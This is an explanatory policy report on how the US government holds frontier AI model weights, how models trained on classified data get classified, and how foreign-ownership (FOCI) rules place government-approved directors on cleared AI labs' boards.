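A vendor can also install a small version of its cloud in a government building, with no link to the vendor's network. This suits sites that must keep working when their communications fail. Even if the vendor's employees hold every password, the agency controls the doors, the power supply and the disks. If the vendor has no staff on site, it wouldn't know that someone had copied a disk unless someone told it. The published wording of OpenAI's cloud-only condition doesn't clearly exclude such a system.

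### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos, is the clearest public case of US government custody of a frontier lab's weights. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its "o-series" reasoning models there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August 2025 that o3 was running on the machine, which the laboratory's director called "a government computing resource". A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The administrators may therefore be contractor employees, but they work on a government machine at a government site.

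Accounts differ on when the weights entered a classified system. The laboratory's announcement, before mentioning o3, says Venado moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August, three months after the briefcases arrived, and reports that scientists used the model for a wide range of research before then. If Vox is right, o3's weights were on a government machine over the summer before it joined a classified network.

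Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main nuclear weapons laboratories, share the system for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The system has no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI can't monitor or update the model remotely. Neither Los Alamos nor Vox describes any technical barrier that would stop the site's administrators from copying the weights.

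When a Vox reporter visited in January 2026, Venado was on the secure network and in heavy demand. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, said, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." This dependence gives OpenAI only limited leverage. It could decline to supply a newer model, but it has no evident way to take back the one it delivered.

NNSA (2026) announced plans in July for two more machines, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build using Nvidia's computing platform. Vox reported that one is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Both are meant for AI, so each could hold more models from private labs.

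The Pentagon contracts made public so far contain no clause that transfers weights. That is weak evidence about the government as a whole, because OpenAI delivered its weights to Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory, under a separate agreement.

### Open-weight suppliers

An open model of the kind Reflection plans to release is designed to let users, including governments, hold the weights themselves. An agency can copy the weights onto as many networks as it likes without this being a security breach, and it can train the model to refuse fewer requests. It doesn't need to tell anyone outside the agency. The developer can still attach licence conditions, but would struggle to detect violations on a classified network.

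Officials learn little about a lab's unreleased work from holding a copy of an open model, but they gain an alternative supplier. DefenseScoop quoted the Pentagon's Emil Michael telling CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". A good open model would make it easier for the Pentagon to reject a proprietary lab's terms, because that lab could not cut off the Pentagon's copies of the open model.

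### What encryption and key control can prevent

A thief who takes an encrypted disk without the key can't use the weights on it, so encryption works well for backups, discarded equipment and disks sent by courier. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in memory, where an administrator can read them.

Hardware-protected execution, often called confidential computing, tries to close this gap. It works roughly as follows:

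1. The processor sets aside a region of memory that neither the operating system nor its administrators can read.
2. The chip produces a signed report of the software running in that region.
3. A key server controlled by the lab checks the report against the software it has approved.
4. If they match, it sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected region.

This could stop an administrator who has the passwords but can't tamper with the chips. It is weaker against a host that owns the hardware and can work on it undisturbed. Researchers have extracted secret keys from such processors by attaching equipment to the memory connections, and an attacker with those keys can forge the report in step 2. On a closed network, the key server also has to be inside the network, probably in the host's building, unless a cleared lab employee brings in the key each time.

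Split key control requires both the lab and the host to agree before anyone can decrypt the file. In the simplest version, the lab generates a random string A, as long as the key K, and combines the two bit by bit to make B = K XOR A. The lab keeps A and gives B to the host. Neither string alone reveals anything about K, but combining them restores it. The host can't decrypt a stored backup by itself, and the lab can refuse to help load the model onto a second machine.

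The protection weakens once both parties have supplied their strings, because the complete key or the decrypted weights must then exist somewhere in the host's machine. A host that can read the machine's memory can keep either one. To retain control, the lab would have to supply its string at every restart, which would also let it stop the model from starting. That conflicts with the policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on.

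None of these methods limits what the host can learn by using the model. An agency with unlimited access could ask it millions of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The agency would get an imitation rather than the original weights, but a lab that can't see the prompts would be unlikely to notice the distillation.

Section 117.18 doesn't mention hardware-protected execution or split keys. It is meant to prevent unauthorised disclosure of classified information and largely doesn't cover a lab's commercial secrets. A lab that wants these protections will probably have to negotiate them in its contract.

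### New computing facilities and model exchanges

NSPM-11, which Trump signed in June 2026, could put more copies of frontier models on more government machines. Section 4(b) gave White House officials 90 days to draw up a plan for agencies' access to advanced computing. The plan should include "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements" and a test range for national security uses of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the computing facilities are for running future AI systems at scale.

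Section 4(b) doesn't specify who will own or operate the facilities. The government could pay cloud companies to run them, which might leave the weights with private companies, or it could run them itself, as at Los Alamos. The choice will largely determine whether the government routinely holds the weights of frontier models. The plan also depends on funding from Congress.

Section 4(f) of the memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a closed computing environment authorised for classified data. The memorandum doesn't define an exchange, which could be a shared service, where one copy of a model serves several enclaves, or a library from which each agency takes its own copy of the weights. With a library,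 more agencies would hold copies, and the weights would be only as safe as the least secure enclave that took them.

The exchanges may mostly hold models that agencies have built or adapted for themselves. If they include commercial models, a lab's contract would need to specify which agencies may use its model and whether they may copy it. For example, an exchange shared with the NSA would make OpenAI's exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies much harder to police.

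According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal, both provisions are meant to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, and will need sustained funding and cooperation between agencies. The computing plan was due by the end of September 2026 and the exchanges by the end of October. The memorandum has a classified annex and doesn't require agencies to publish the plan or the rules of the exchanges. A lab without cleared staff may therefore struggle to find out how many enclaves could receive its model.

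## When a model trained on classified data becomes classified

A model can look up classified documents in a separate library and answer questions about them without any change to its weights. Training on the documents alters the weights, so if a lab helps an agency train a model on Secret reports, the resulting file may be Secret too. Most of the lab's staff could then not lawfully open it. Officials wrote most of the rules on this question with documents in mind.

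### Who decides that information is secret

An original classification decision makes information secret for the first time. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official can make one only if:

- the official has written authority to classify
- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government
- the information concerns a listed subject, such as weapons, intelligence methods or technology related to national security
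- its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage that the official can identify or describe

Officials must not classify information if they significantly doubt that it needs to be secret, though nobody can enforce this rule in court. They also must not classify information to restrain competition or spare an agency embarrassment.

Lab employees who handle classified information regularly make derivative classification decisions, though they can't make original ones. According to eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, contractor staff make a derivative decision when they put existing secrets into something they write, whether they copy the secrets, reword them or "generate in new form" what a classified source contains. An engineer who summarises a Secret report in an email has to mark the email Secret. Staff take the marking from the original document or from a classification guide,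 in which an official lists which information about a subject is classified, at what level and for how long. The contracting agency supplies the guidance and makes the final decisions about it.

Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal a sensitive connection that none reveals alone. For example, a thousand supply contracts that might each be harmless could together show where the army is developing a new weapon. Training combines facts on a much larger scale, so a model trained only on unclassified military records could still need to be classified.

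### Nuclear information is a separate case

The executive order doesn't cover information that a private company produces for itself and that the government doesn't own or control. The Atomic Energy Act does cover such information if it is about nuclear weapons or materials. eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

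New information that fits this definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the Energy Department's classification director decides otherwise, which is why people call nuclear secrets "born classified". The presumption is limited, because the director starts from the position that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. The director must also ask whether release would pose an undue risk, and can't classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need.

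The department can classify information that a private person generated without any government contract. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can do this, and the decision must be in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, but the notice need not reveal any details. It is not entirely clear how this fits with the presumption, because a lab might have to protect a new nuclear finding as secret before either official has made a decision.

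### Whether a weights file contains a secret

The executive order defines a document as recorded information in any medium, so a weights file can be a document. It is harder to say whether the file contains the secrets in its training data.

A compressed Secret report is still Secret, even though nobody can read it in that form. If a particular prompt reliably makes a model print a paragraph of that report, it seems right to treat the model as containing the paragraph. The phrase "generate in new form" also fits a model that paraphrases its training data. The nuclear rules are even clearer, because they define classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information.

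Training makes small changes to numbers that all the training examples share, and many documents leave nothing that anyone could recover. A cleared analyst who has read Secret reports can still write an unclassified memo if it doesn't reveal their contents. If exposure alone made a model classified, an agency would have to restrict a model that had learned only page layout from Secret reports.

*Securing Sensitive AI*, a blog post by the vendor Everforth ECS, states that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". That goes further than the executive order, but the attacks the post describes are a good reason for caution. An attacker who can only query a model may be able to work out whether a particular item was in its training data. An attacker who has the weights can analyse them to reconstruct training data or infer what kind of sensor produced it.

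An agency could test for this by planting distinctive phrases in the training data and counting how many the model later repeats. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make. If each attempt has probability p of producing a passage, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A passage that appears once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000. A model may therefore be safe to offer as a service but unsafe to hand over as a file, because a user whose queries the agency limits and logs might never see the passage, while a thief with the weights can keep trying.

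### What official guidance exists

*ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), covers any model that has been exposed to classified data. It requires each intelligence agency's chief AI officer to decide whether the model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" that data.

If the officer finds such potential, the agency must by default give everything the model produces the highest classification and the tightest restrictions of any data the model has been exposed to. If a model were trained on a million Secret pages and one Top Secret page, all its answers would therefore be classified Top Secret, even those about the weather, unless existing guidance justified a lower marking. If the officer finds no such potential, staff classify the model's answers as they would similar work done without AI.

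The model must also run on systems approved for the data it handles, the data it could recreate and "the capabilities that the AI itself reveals". The last condition could apply to a model that never reproduces its training data. For example, a model that is unusually good at spotting one type of submarine could show an adversary that American sensors can detect that type.

An official with original classification authority decides the classification status of the model itself and may record the decision in a classification guide. The directive leaves the method for judging "reasonable potential" to later guidelines, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model until they have a common test. The directive also directs agencies to enter their models in a central registry, which could show officials which models a lab had supplied and where they came from.

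The directive covers AI that companies develop for intelligence agencies, but it doesn't bind the whole Pentagon. The department's guide to AI cybersecurity, DoD (2025), mostly doesn't address classification, but it recommends that system owners review their models' outputs and consider whether the system needs a different security category. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, or ISOO (2026), told agency staff not to put classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to unaccredited environments. Its notice distinguishes between systems that keep learning from their users and systems that stay fixed after deployment, but it has no rule for classifying a trained model.

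Government lawyers have faced a similar question about surveillance. Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that an agency acquiring a commercial model could arguably have "collected" the personal data in its training set. A summary, *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, says the agencies' lawyers concluded that acquiring a model does not by itself amount to collection. So in both areas officials have avoided treating a model as just the sum of its training data.

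Ordinary markings don't suit weights very well either. A derivative classifier must list the sources and apply the longest period of secrecy among them, which is possible for a training set if the records are good. Agencies must also normally mark which portions of a document are classified. Nobody can do that for individual weights, because a secret the model has learned may be spread across millions of them.

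The Pentagon may soon use AI to help with classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that a memorandum of 5 October ordered a small trial within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Under the executive order, an individual must still make those decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce errors but might also spread them faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together secrets from separately declassified facts. If a lab's contract relied on a mistaken entry in the system, the lab might unknowingly store a classified model on the wrong network.

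### A worked example with an adapter

Suppose a lab sells an unclassified base model, and an agency wants a version that knows the contents of its Secret reports. The lab could freeze the base model and train an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts it. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, each large table of weights W gets a correction made by multiplying two thin tables, B and A:

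W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter for that table contains 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The agency can load the two files side by side or merge them into a new file, W′.

If tests show that the adapted model can reproduce parts of the Secret reports, the files would probably have this status:

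| File | Likely classification | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, W | Unclassified | The lab, and anyone the lab allows |
| Adapter, BA | Secret | Cleared people with a need-to-know, on a system approved for Secret data |
| Merged model, W′ | Secret | The same people, on the same kind of system |

The adapter is Secret even though it does nothing useful without the base model, because it holds everything the model learned from the reports. The merged model has to be classified at least as high as the adapter, because anyone who has both the merged weights W′ and the base weights W can subtract W from W′ to recover the adapter's update, BA.

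The executive order encourages people to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum so that the rest of a document can stay unclassified. An adapter does much the same for a model. The lab can keep improving and selling the base model, while the agency guards only the adapter, which is a small file. If the agency instead retrained all the weights on a mixture of secret and public data, there would be no small file to separate.

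If the tests found no potential to reveal the reports, an official might decide that the adapter was unclassified. The lab's staff shouldn't make that decision, because the agency has the final say and the adapter might still reveal a secret capability. A lab that disagrees with the agency can formally challenge the decision in writing. If the agency hasn't answered within 60 days, the lab asks DCSA or whichever agency oversees its clearance for help, and after 120 days it can appeal to a panel of several agencies. Until the dispute is resolved, the lab must protect the file at the higher of the two disputed levels.

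### If the merged model reaches an unclassified cluster

If an engineer mistakenly copies the merged model onto the lab's commercial cluster, the lab has to report a data spill and remove the file. It also has to find every backup, and any model that staff have since trained from the merged model or on its answers, because those models may contain the same secrets.

The base model remains unclassified, but the lab could lose a copy of it if the clean-up involves wiping a disk that also holds the model trained on classified data. Keeping a clean copy on separate equipment avoids this.

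Spills can also happen between two classified systems. A blog post on the Canisius University site describes a Secret model that turns out to reveal Top Secret information. The model would become Top Secret, and staff would have to take it offline and start cleaning the machine. A model may therefore need a new review whenever someone discovers it can answer a question its owners thought it couldn't.

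If the merged model leaked onto the internet, it would still be classified. Under the regulations published in the eCFR, contractors must keep protecting leaked classified information until the contracting agency formally tells them otherwise, and must notify the agency that oversees them if an employee downloads it. The lab's engineers therefore couldn't freely download their own leaked model to find out what had gone wrong, although members of the public could run it.

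### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

The Pentagon has discussed training commercial models on classified data. MIT Technology Review reported the plan on 17 March 2026, citing a US defence official. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, this was the first known indication that developers of large language models might train them directly on classified data. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

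Staff would train a military version from a copy of a company's model, using classified data in data centres accredited for classified work. The company's employees would see the data only rarely, and only with the right clearance. The Pentagon planned to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the trained models performed.

Most of what the government has announced since then concerns running models rather than training them. The May agreements allow models to be deployed on classified networks, and the White House described the computing facilities planned under its June memorandum as places to run future AI systems. In September Vincent described the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", but that platform handles only unclassified data. OpenAI's contract does include refining "Mission Models", but the redactions conceal whether that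 involves training on classified data.

The plan would require placing a copy of the lab's model in an accredited centre. Whether the government had custody of the weights during training would depend on who administered the centre.

### Who owns the resulting weights

The Pentagon would keep ownership of the training data, but The Decoder's summary doesn't mention who would own the trained weights. Owning the data doesn't determine who owns the weights, because nearly all of the model's general ability would come from the lab's earlier training.

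The contract would have to settle who owns which weights, and an adapter makes the division easier. The lab could keep all rights to the base weights W while the agency owned the adapter BA. The agency would still need the lab's base model, since the adapter works properly only with the model it was trained for. If the lab withdrew its licence, the agency would still have the classified adapter but could no longer lawfully use it as intended. If the agency kept a copy of the base model, the lab would have to rely on the contract to stop the agency from using it.

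Under the executive order, the government can classify a model it doesn't own if the information in it was produced for the government or is under government control. A lab could therefore own a merged model but have no right to look at it. When a classified contract ends, the lab must return everything the government provided and hand over everything it was due to deliver, though it can keep copies for two years unless the agency objects. If the contract lists a trained model as a deliverable, that model would go to the government.

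Once a copy of the lab's weights has been trained on classified data, it has to stay on classified systems, even if the contract leaves every right with the lab. A lab without cleared staff and approved storage can't take the copy back and can only ask the agency to destroy it. A lab that wants to be able to leave should therefore insist that the classified training be confined to an adapter, and that the base model be kept as a separate file that the agency agrees to delete.

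### When a lab's own tests produce secrets

Labs test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and a successful test may itself produce dangerous information. For nuclear weapons, labs also have trouble judging the results because the facts needed to check them are secret. Anthropic said in a press release quoted by Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone".

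Anthropic therefore worked with NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) noted that President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies, in a memorandum the month before, to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic and NNSA had spent more than a year on ways to deploy Claude safely in Top Secret environments.

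They also built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and worrying ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. The developers wrote more than 300 artificial prompts, partly to avoid using customers' conversations, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives its accuracy as 96% in preliminary testing, which would be about 12 mistakes in 300 prompts. Anthropic has since used the classifier on Claude's ordinary traffic and said it would share the approach with other developers.

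This design lets a lab benefit from secret knowledge without receiving much of it. NNSA's experts could mark a prompt as worrying without explaining the physics, and Anthropic could run the finished classifier on unclassified servers. The experts probably learned a lot about how Claude handles nuclear questions. The published descriptions of the classifier don't suggest that Anthropic had to hand over Claude's weights to build it.

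Suppose a lab is testing a model on its own, and the model produces a detailed and workable design for part of a nuclear weapon. The design would fit the definition of Restricted Data even if the model had assembled it entirely from public sources. The nuclear rules also allow officials to classify a large collection of unclassified facts because of how they are selected or arranged. The secretary of energy could classify the design, and the lab's test logs would then be classified matter.

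Read literally, the phrase "contains or reveals" could also cover the model's weights. Classifying the weights of a model on public sale would be extreme, and the department would have reasons to hold back, because it must consider how widely known the information already is and how the public would benefit from its release. It seems much more likely to classify the test results and ask the lab to block similar answers. But even if officials never use the power, it gives them considerable leverage over a lab whose model can reveal too much about nuclear weapons. If they did use it, the public would at least learn from the Federal Register notice that something had happened.

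The government has much less power over tests for biological or cyber weapons. If a lab pays for such a test, runs it alone and uses no government information, the executive order gives officials no basis to classify the results. Officials can have a basis if the lab runs the test for an agency or builds it from classified material. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements allow it to give labs test datasets for military uses of AI. A lab that wants to publish its safety findings should therefore keep its own tests separate from any that use those datasets.

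## Foreign ownership rules and the boards they create

Before a lab can receive classified test data or train a model on classified information, US officials must be satisfied that no foreign investor could use its position to get access to that information. The government calls this problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). To keep foreign states out of cleared companies, the FOCI rules can require a company to appoint directors whom US officials have approved.

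### The legal test

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* contains the test that applies across the government. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations, in a way that could either:

- give someone unauthorised access to classified information, or
- harm the company's performance of a classified contract.

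A foreign interest can be a foreign government, a business organised under foreign law, or any person who is not a US citizen or national. Its power may come from shares, a contract, or the ability to influence the appointment of a single director. That power counts even if it has never been used. A foreign fund with the right to appoint a director could therefore put a lab under FOCI despite leaving the seat empty for years.

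The foreign-ownership test sets no minimum stake, and an investor can meet it without access to classified information. A foreign shareholder might meet it, for example, by having the power to make a lab move its best engineers off a Pentagon project.

Section 117.11 of the NISPOM at one point uses "the foreign government" where the government-wide rule uses "the foreign interest". A strict reading would leave out private investors. DCSA evidently doesn't read it that way, because its published examples involve a British individual and a Danish corporation.

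Officials weigh eight factors together, including the record of espionage against American targets, the company's compliance record, the sensitivity of the information, the size and source of the foreign stake, any security agreements with the investor's country, and whether a foreign government owns part of the company. The last factor is anything else that shows a foreign interest could influence the company. Officials can therefore treat two investors with identical shareholdings differently if they come from different countries.

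### The disclosure form

A company declares its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. It files the form when it applies for a clearance and again when the answers change significantly.

The main ownership threshold is 5%. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the 2025 version of the form requires a company to identify everyone who owns or controls any entity with a stake of 5% or more, though the firm thought the wording could be clearer. Companies must also report foreign ownership by country. If a fund in Luxembourg holds 6% of a lab, the lab has to find out who owns or controls the fund. Verstein, a law professor who studied these rules in *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018), expected officials to assume the worst when a company can't or won't find out.

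Verstein also describes a revenue test in the 2008 version of the form. Companies had to report if a single foreign person supplied more than 5% of their revenue or net income, or if foreign persons together supplied more than 30%. A lab that sells subscriptions worldwide could easily exceed the 30% threshold with no foreign shareholders.

The form also covers individuals. Dechert's *Dealmakers on Notice* explains that executives, directors and consultants who hold positions with foreign entities must now complete a standard statement about those positions. Directors and observers whom a foreign investor places on a board may also have to be reported.

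When a company answers "yes" on the form, DCSA decides how much the answer matters and what to do about it. The answer alone does not put the company under FOCI, and the company can appeal DCSA's decision through government channels.

### Reporting a deal before it happens

Under section 117.8 (eCFR), a cleared company must give DCSA written details as soon as it starts talks that could reasonably end with a foreign interest owning or controlling it. The company must also forward a copy of any Schedule 13D it has received from the investor. US securities law requires this disclosure from many buyers of more than 5% of a listed company.

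Once the company starts negotiating a merger, acquisition or takeover, section 117.11 adds further duties. The company must name the investor, describe the type of deal and propose a remedy for the foreign influence. It also hands over loan, purchase and shareholder agreements, bylaws, annual reports and its filings with other agencies. DCSA could therefore know about the sale of a lab well before most of the lab's staff. (CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, examines the same deal separately.)

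A company doesn't have to report talks about a smaller investment unless the investment could reasonably lead to control. It reports smaller investments as a "material change" to its form, but the rules don't define that phrase. In *Responses to FRN Comments*, a compilation of comments on the revised form, a security officer with 30 years' experience warned that some companies would report too little and others too much. The ambiguity is awkward for a lab that raises money from many investors several times a year.

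A company already under FOCI can't get a new clearance until DCSA accepts a remedy. An existing clearance can continue while the company negotiates in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. If the company won't agree to a remedy, DCSA must invalidate the clearance, and if no remedy would work, DCSA must revoke it.

### The five remedies

The remedies for foreign ownership range from a board resolution to the transfer of the shares. Some make it easier than others for a company to get access to "proscribed information", which consists of Top Secret information, communications-security material, special access programs, compartmented intelligence and Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. The table combines the rules in eCFR with the board sizes in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

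| Remedy | When it may be enough | Who joins or controls the board | Proscribed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign holder can't elect a director and has no other right to a seat | Nobody new | No special limit stated |
| Security control agreement | The holder has a right to a seat but doesn't control the company | At least one outside director | No limit |
| Special security agreement | The holder effectively owns or controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two uncleared directors for the owner | Usually needs a national interest determination |
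| Proxy agreement | Same as above | Three proxy holders, who use the owner's votes and elect any other directors | No limit |
| Voting trust | Same as above | Three trustees, who also take legal title to the shares | No limit |

DCSA approves the outside directors, proxy holders and trustees. They must all be US citizens who live in the United States, hold clearances at the same level as the company's and have no previous involvement with the company or the foreign owner.

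A board resolution changes a company the least. The board identifies the foreign shareholder and its shares, certifies that it can keep the shareholder away from classified information, and confirms to DCSA each year that the arrangement still works. ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a compliance vendor's guide, describes a stricter form of resolution as DCSA's most common FOCI remedy.

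The choice between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement matters more. Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps a voice in running the business but can't have a majority on the board, and the company usually needs a national interest determination before it can see proscribed information. DCSA makes the determination, but the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Energy and the NSA must each agree to release the kind of information they control. They have 30 days to respond and can extend that by asking questions. A frontier lab under such an agreement would soon face this requirement, since models such as Claude Gov already handle Top Secret documents.

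A proxy agreement avoids the problem by removing the owner from almost every decision. The owner must still approve mergers, dissolution, bankruptcy, the sale of a substantial part of the company's assets, and any pledge of its assets or shares as security. Otherwise the proxy holders run the company, which must be able to survive as an independent business. Voting trusts work nearly the same way, but Verstein found that companies had practically stopped using them.

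When foreign influence comes from something other than shares, DCSA can ask the company to change a loan, earn less of its income abroad or separate the part of the business that does classified work, and it can combine these remedies with others. Section 117.11 reserves the government's right to impose "any security method, safeguard, or restriction" it thinks necessary, and new intelligence about a foreign threat can justify changing the terms. A lab could face stricter conditions because of something its investor's government had done, even if the lab had changed nothing.

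### The security committee and the control plans

Every remedy except a board resolution requires a government security committee, a permanent committee of the company's board. It normally consists of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, together with directors who are also cleared officers of the company. The foreign owner's representatives don't sit on it. The committee makes sure the company follows the security rules, and it investigates and reports violations. The facility security officer works under its authority, and management can't replace that officer unless the committee's chair agrees.

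The company also writes several plans for DCSA's approval. One of them, the technology control plan, limits what foreign employees and visitors can see, using measures such as distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. This could disrupt a lab where many researchers are not US citizens, although the plan covers only information they are not authorised to have, which would exclude most commercial research.

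An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from those of the foreign owner. It must include a detailed description and diagram of the network, covering firewalls, monitoring, maintenance and remote administration. If the plan covered the network holding the lab's weights, DCSA officials could learn which systems connected to the weights and who could administer those systems remotely, though the plan doesn't give them a login or a copy of any file.

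The company may also need a plan covering the services that it and its foreign owner provide to each other, and another showing that they don't share premises.

### Whom the outside directors serve

An outside director sits on the board of a private company but has a duty to the government. Verstein quotes a government training guide that says an outside director "acts on behalf of the US government". The template agreement he obtained claims to override the duties that directors ordinarily owe to shareholders under state law, and requires directors instead to do what they believe serves the national interest. He describes the override as the agreement's claim, and a court might not accept it in full.

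The foreign investor or the company proposes candidates for outside director, but DCSA must approve them, so companies have a reason to pick people the agency will trust, often former military or intelligence officers. These directors are also hard to remove, because the company needs DCSA's consent and an approved successor. A former senior official who spoke to Verstein reported no removals in five years. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025), written for companies with foreign investors, warns that a difficult outside director may respond to a removal attempt by complaining to the government about improper control.

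Under DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, a list archived in 2020, these directors must make sure the agency hears of any known attempt to break the agreement, the security terms of a government contract or export-control law. They must also report material changes. Every year, the chair of the security committee sends DCSA a compliance report that covers past violations, changes of senior managers and board members, and any planned reorganisation, merger or sale. DCSA then meets the committee to discuss how the arrangement is working.

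A director normally sees budgets, strategy papers and plans for new products, so an outside director at a lab could know roughly when the next big training run would start and what it would cost. The public rules don't clearly prevent that director from telling DCSA, though they create no duty to brief officials on the lab's next model. The arrangement gives the government insight and some leverage but not custody of the weights, because the rules don't give the director access to them.

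The committee is responsible for export-controlled matters as well as classified ones. If the government restricted exports of a lab's weights, the committee would have good reason to ask how the lab stored them, even if they had never been on a classified network.

Verstein counted about 400 companies with outside directors or proxy holders, using figures from 2015. Directors in these roles were a minority of the board at 13% of the companies, a majority at 68% and the whole board at 19%. He calls them government representatives, which describes their formal duty but may overstate how much officials control them. DCSA doesn't direct their votes on ordinary business, and some seem to have done very little. People in the industry told him about a retired senior officer who couldn't use a laptop, and another whose jargon only a long-serving assistant could understand. Directors like these would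 tell the government very little about a training run.

If a foreign fund is a passive investor that wants only a financial return, and the outside directors are capable, the fund might have less influence over the lab than the officials who set out to protect the lab from it.

### A worked example: a Gulf sovereign fund

Suppose a lab with a facility clearance and seven directors sells 8% of its shares to a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund. The fund gets no board seat and no right to appoint a director.

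The stake is above 5%, so the lab updates its Form 328 and traces the fund's ownership to the Gulf government. DCSA considers that government's espionage record, any security agreement with the United States and the secrets that the lab handles. It might find no FOCI. If it does find some, a board resolution would probably be enough, since DCSA's example of when to use one is a British national who owns 10% and can't appoint a director. Officials would learn who owned the stake, but nobody would join the lab's board.

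The fund then raises its stake to 15% and gets a seat. It still doesn't control the lab, which resembles DCSA's example of a Danish corporation with 25% and a right to representation. The likely remedy is a security control agreement:

1. The fund appoints its director, who can't have access to classified information.
2. The lab finds an outside director acceptable to DCSA, which brings the board to nine.
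3. The outside director and the lab's cleared officer-directors form a government security committee.
4. The lab writes its technology and communications plans, and DCSA approves them.
5. The committee reports to DCSA every year and meets its officials.

The lab sold another 7% stake and a board seat to a foreign state, and in doing so also gave a seat to someone its own government had approved. That person has only one of nine votes, so the appointment mainly changes what officials can learn.

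DCSA's examples involve private investors from allied countries, and the agency could ask for more from a state-owned fund. It would also consider whether the fund had lent the lab money or was paying for its data centres, because the lab might then depend on the fund far more than a 15% stake suggests. If the fund later gained control, federal law would generally bar the lab from Pentagon contracts involving proscribed information unless the defence secretary granted a waiver. Verstein notes that a proxy agreement or voting trust avoids the need for a waiver.

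The lab might keep the outside director off its main board by seeking clearance only for a subsidiary. DCSA would still count the fund's stake, because it considers the ownership of every parent company. But it might accept an agreement that changed only the subsidiary's board, and the approved director would then see much less of the parent's research.

### Foreign stakes in the leading labs

Anthropic's largest known corporate shareholders are American. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held about 14% and that estimates put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens. Several foreign investors hold smaller or undisclosed amounts. Singapore's sovereign investor GIC says that it and the American firm Coatue led the company's $30 billion funding round in February (GIC (2026)). The May announcement of the next round named GIC as a co-leader and listed Singapore's Temasek, Abu Dhabi's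 MGX and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix among the investors, but gave no percentages (GIC (2026)).

The $30 billion February round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so its investors together bought about 7.9% of the company. GIC would have had to invest $19 billion to reach 5% from that round alone. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune reported in June, 5% was worth about $48 billion. GIC had also invested earlier, but these sums suggest that most of Anthropic's foreign investors are individually below the form's main threshold.

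Foreign investors seem unlikely to win control of Anthropic's board through their votes. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned stock market listing, became public in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run the company through a special class of share, and that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust would take over once enough of them had left. A contractual right to a board seat or a large loan could still count as foreign influence.

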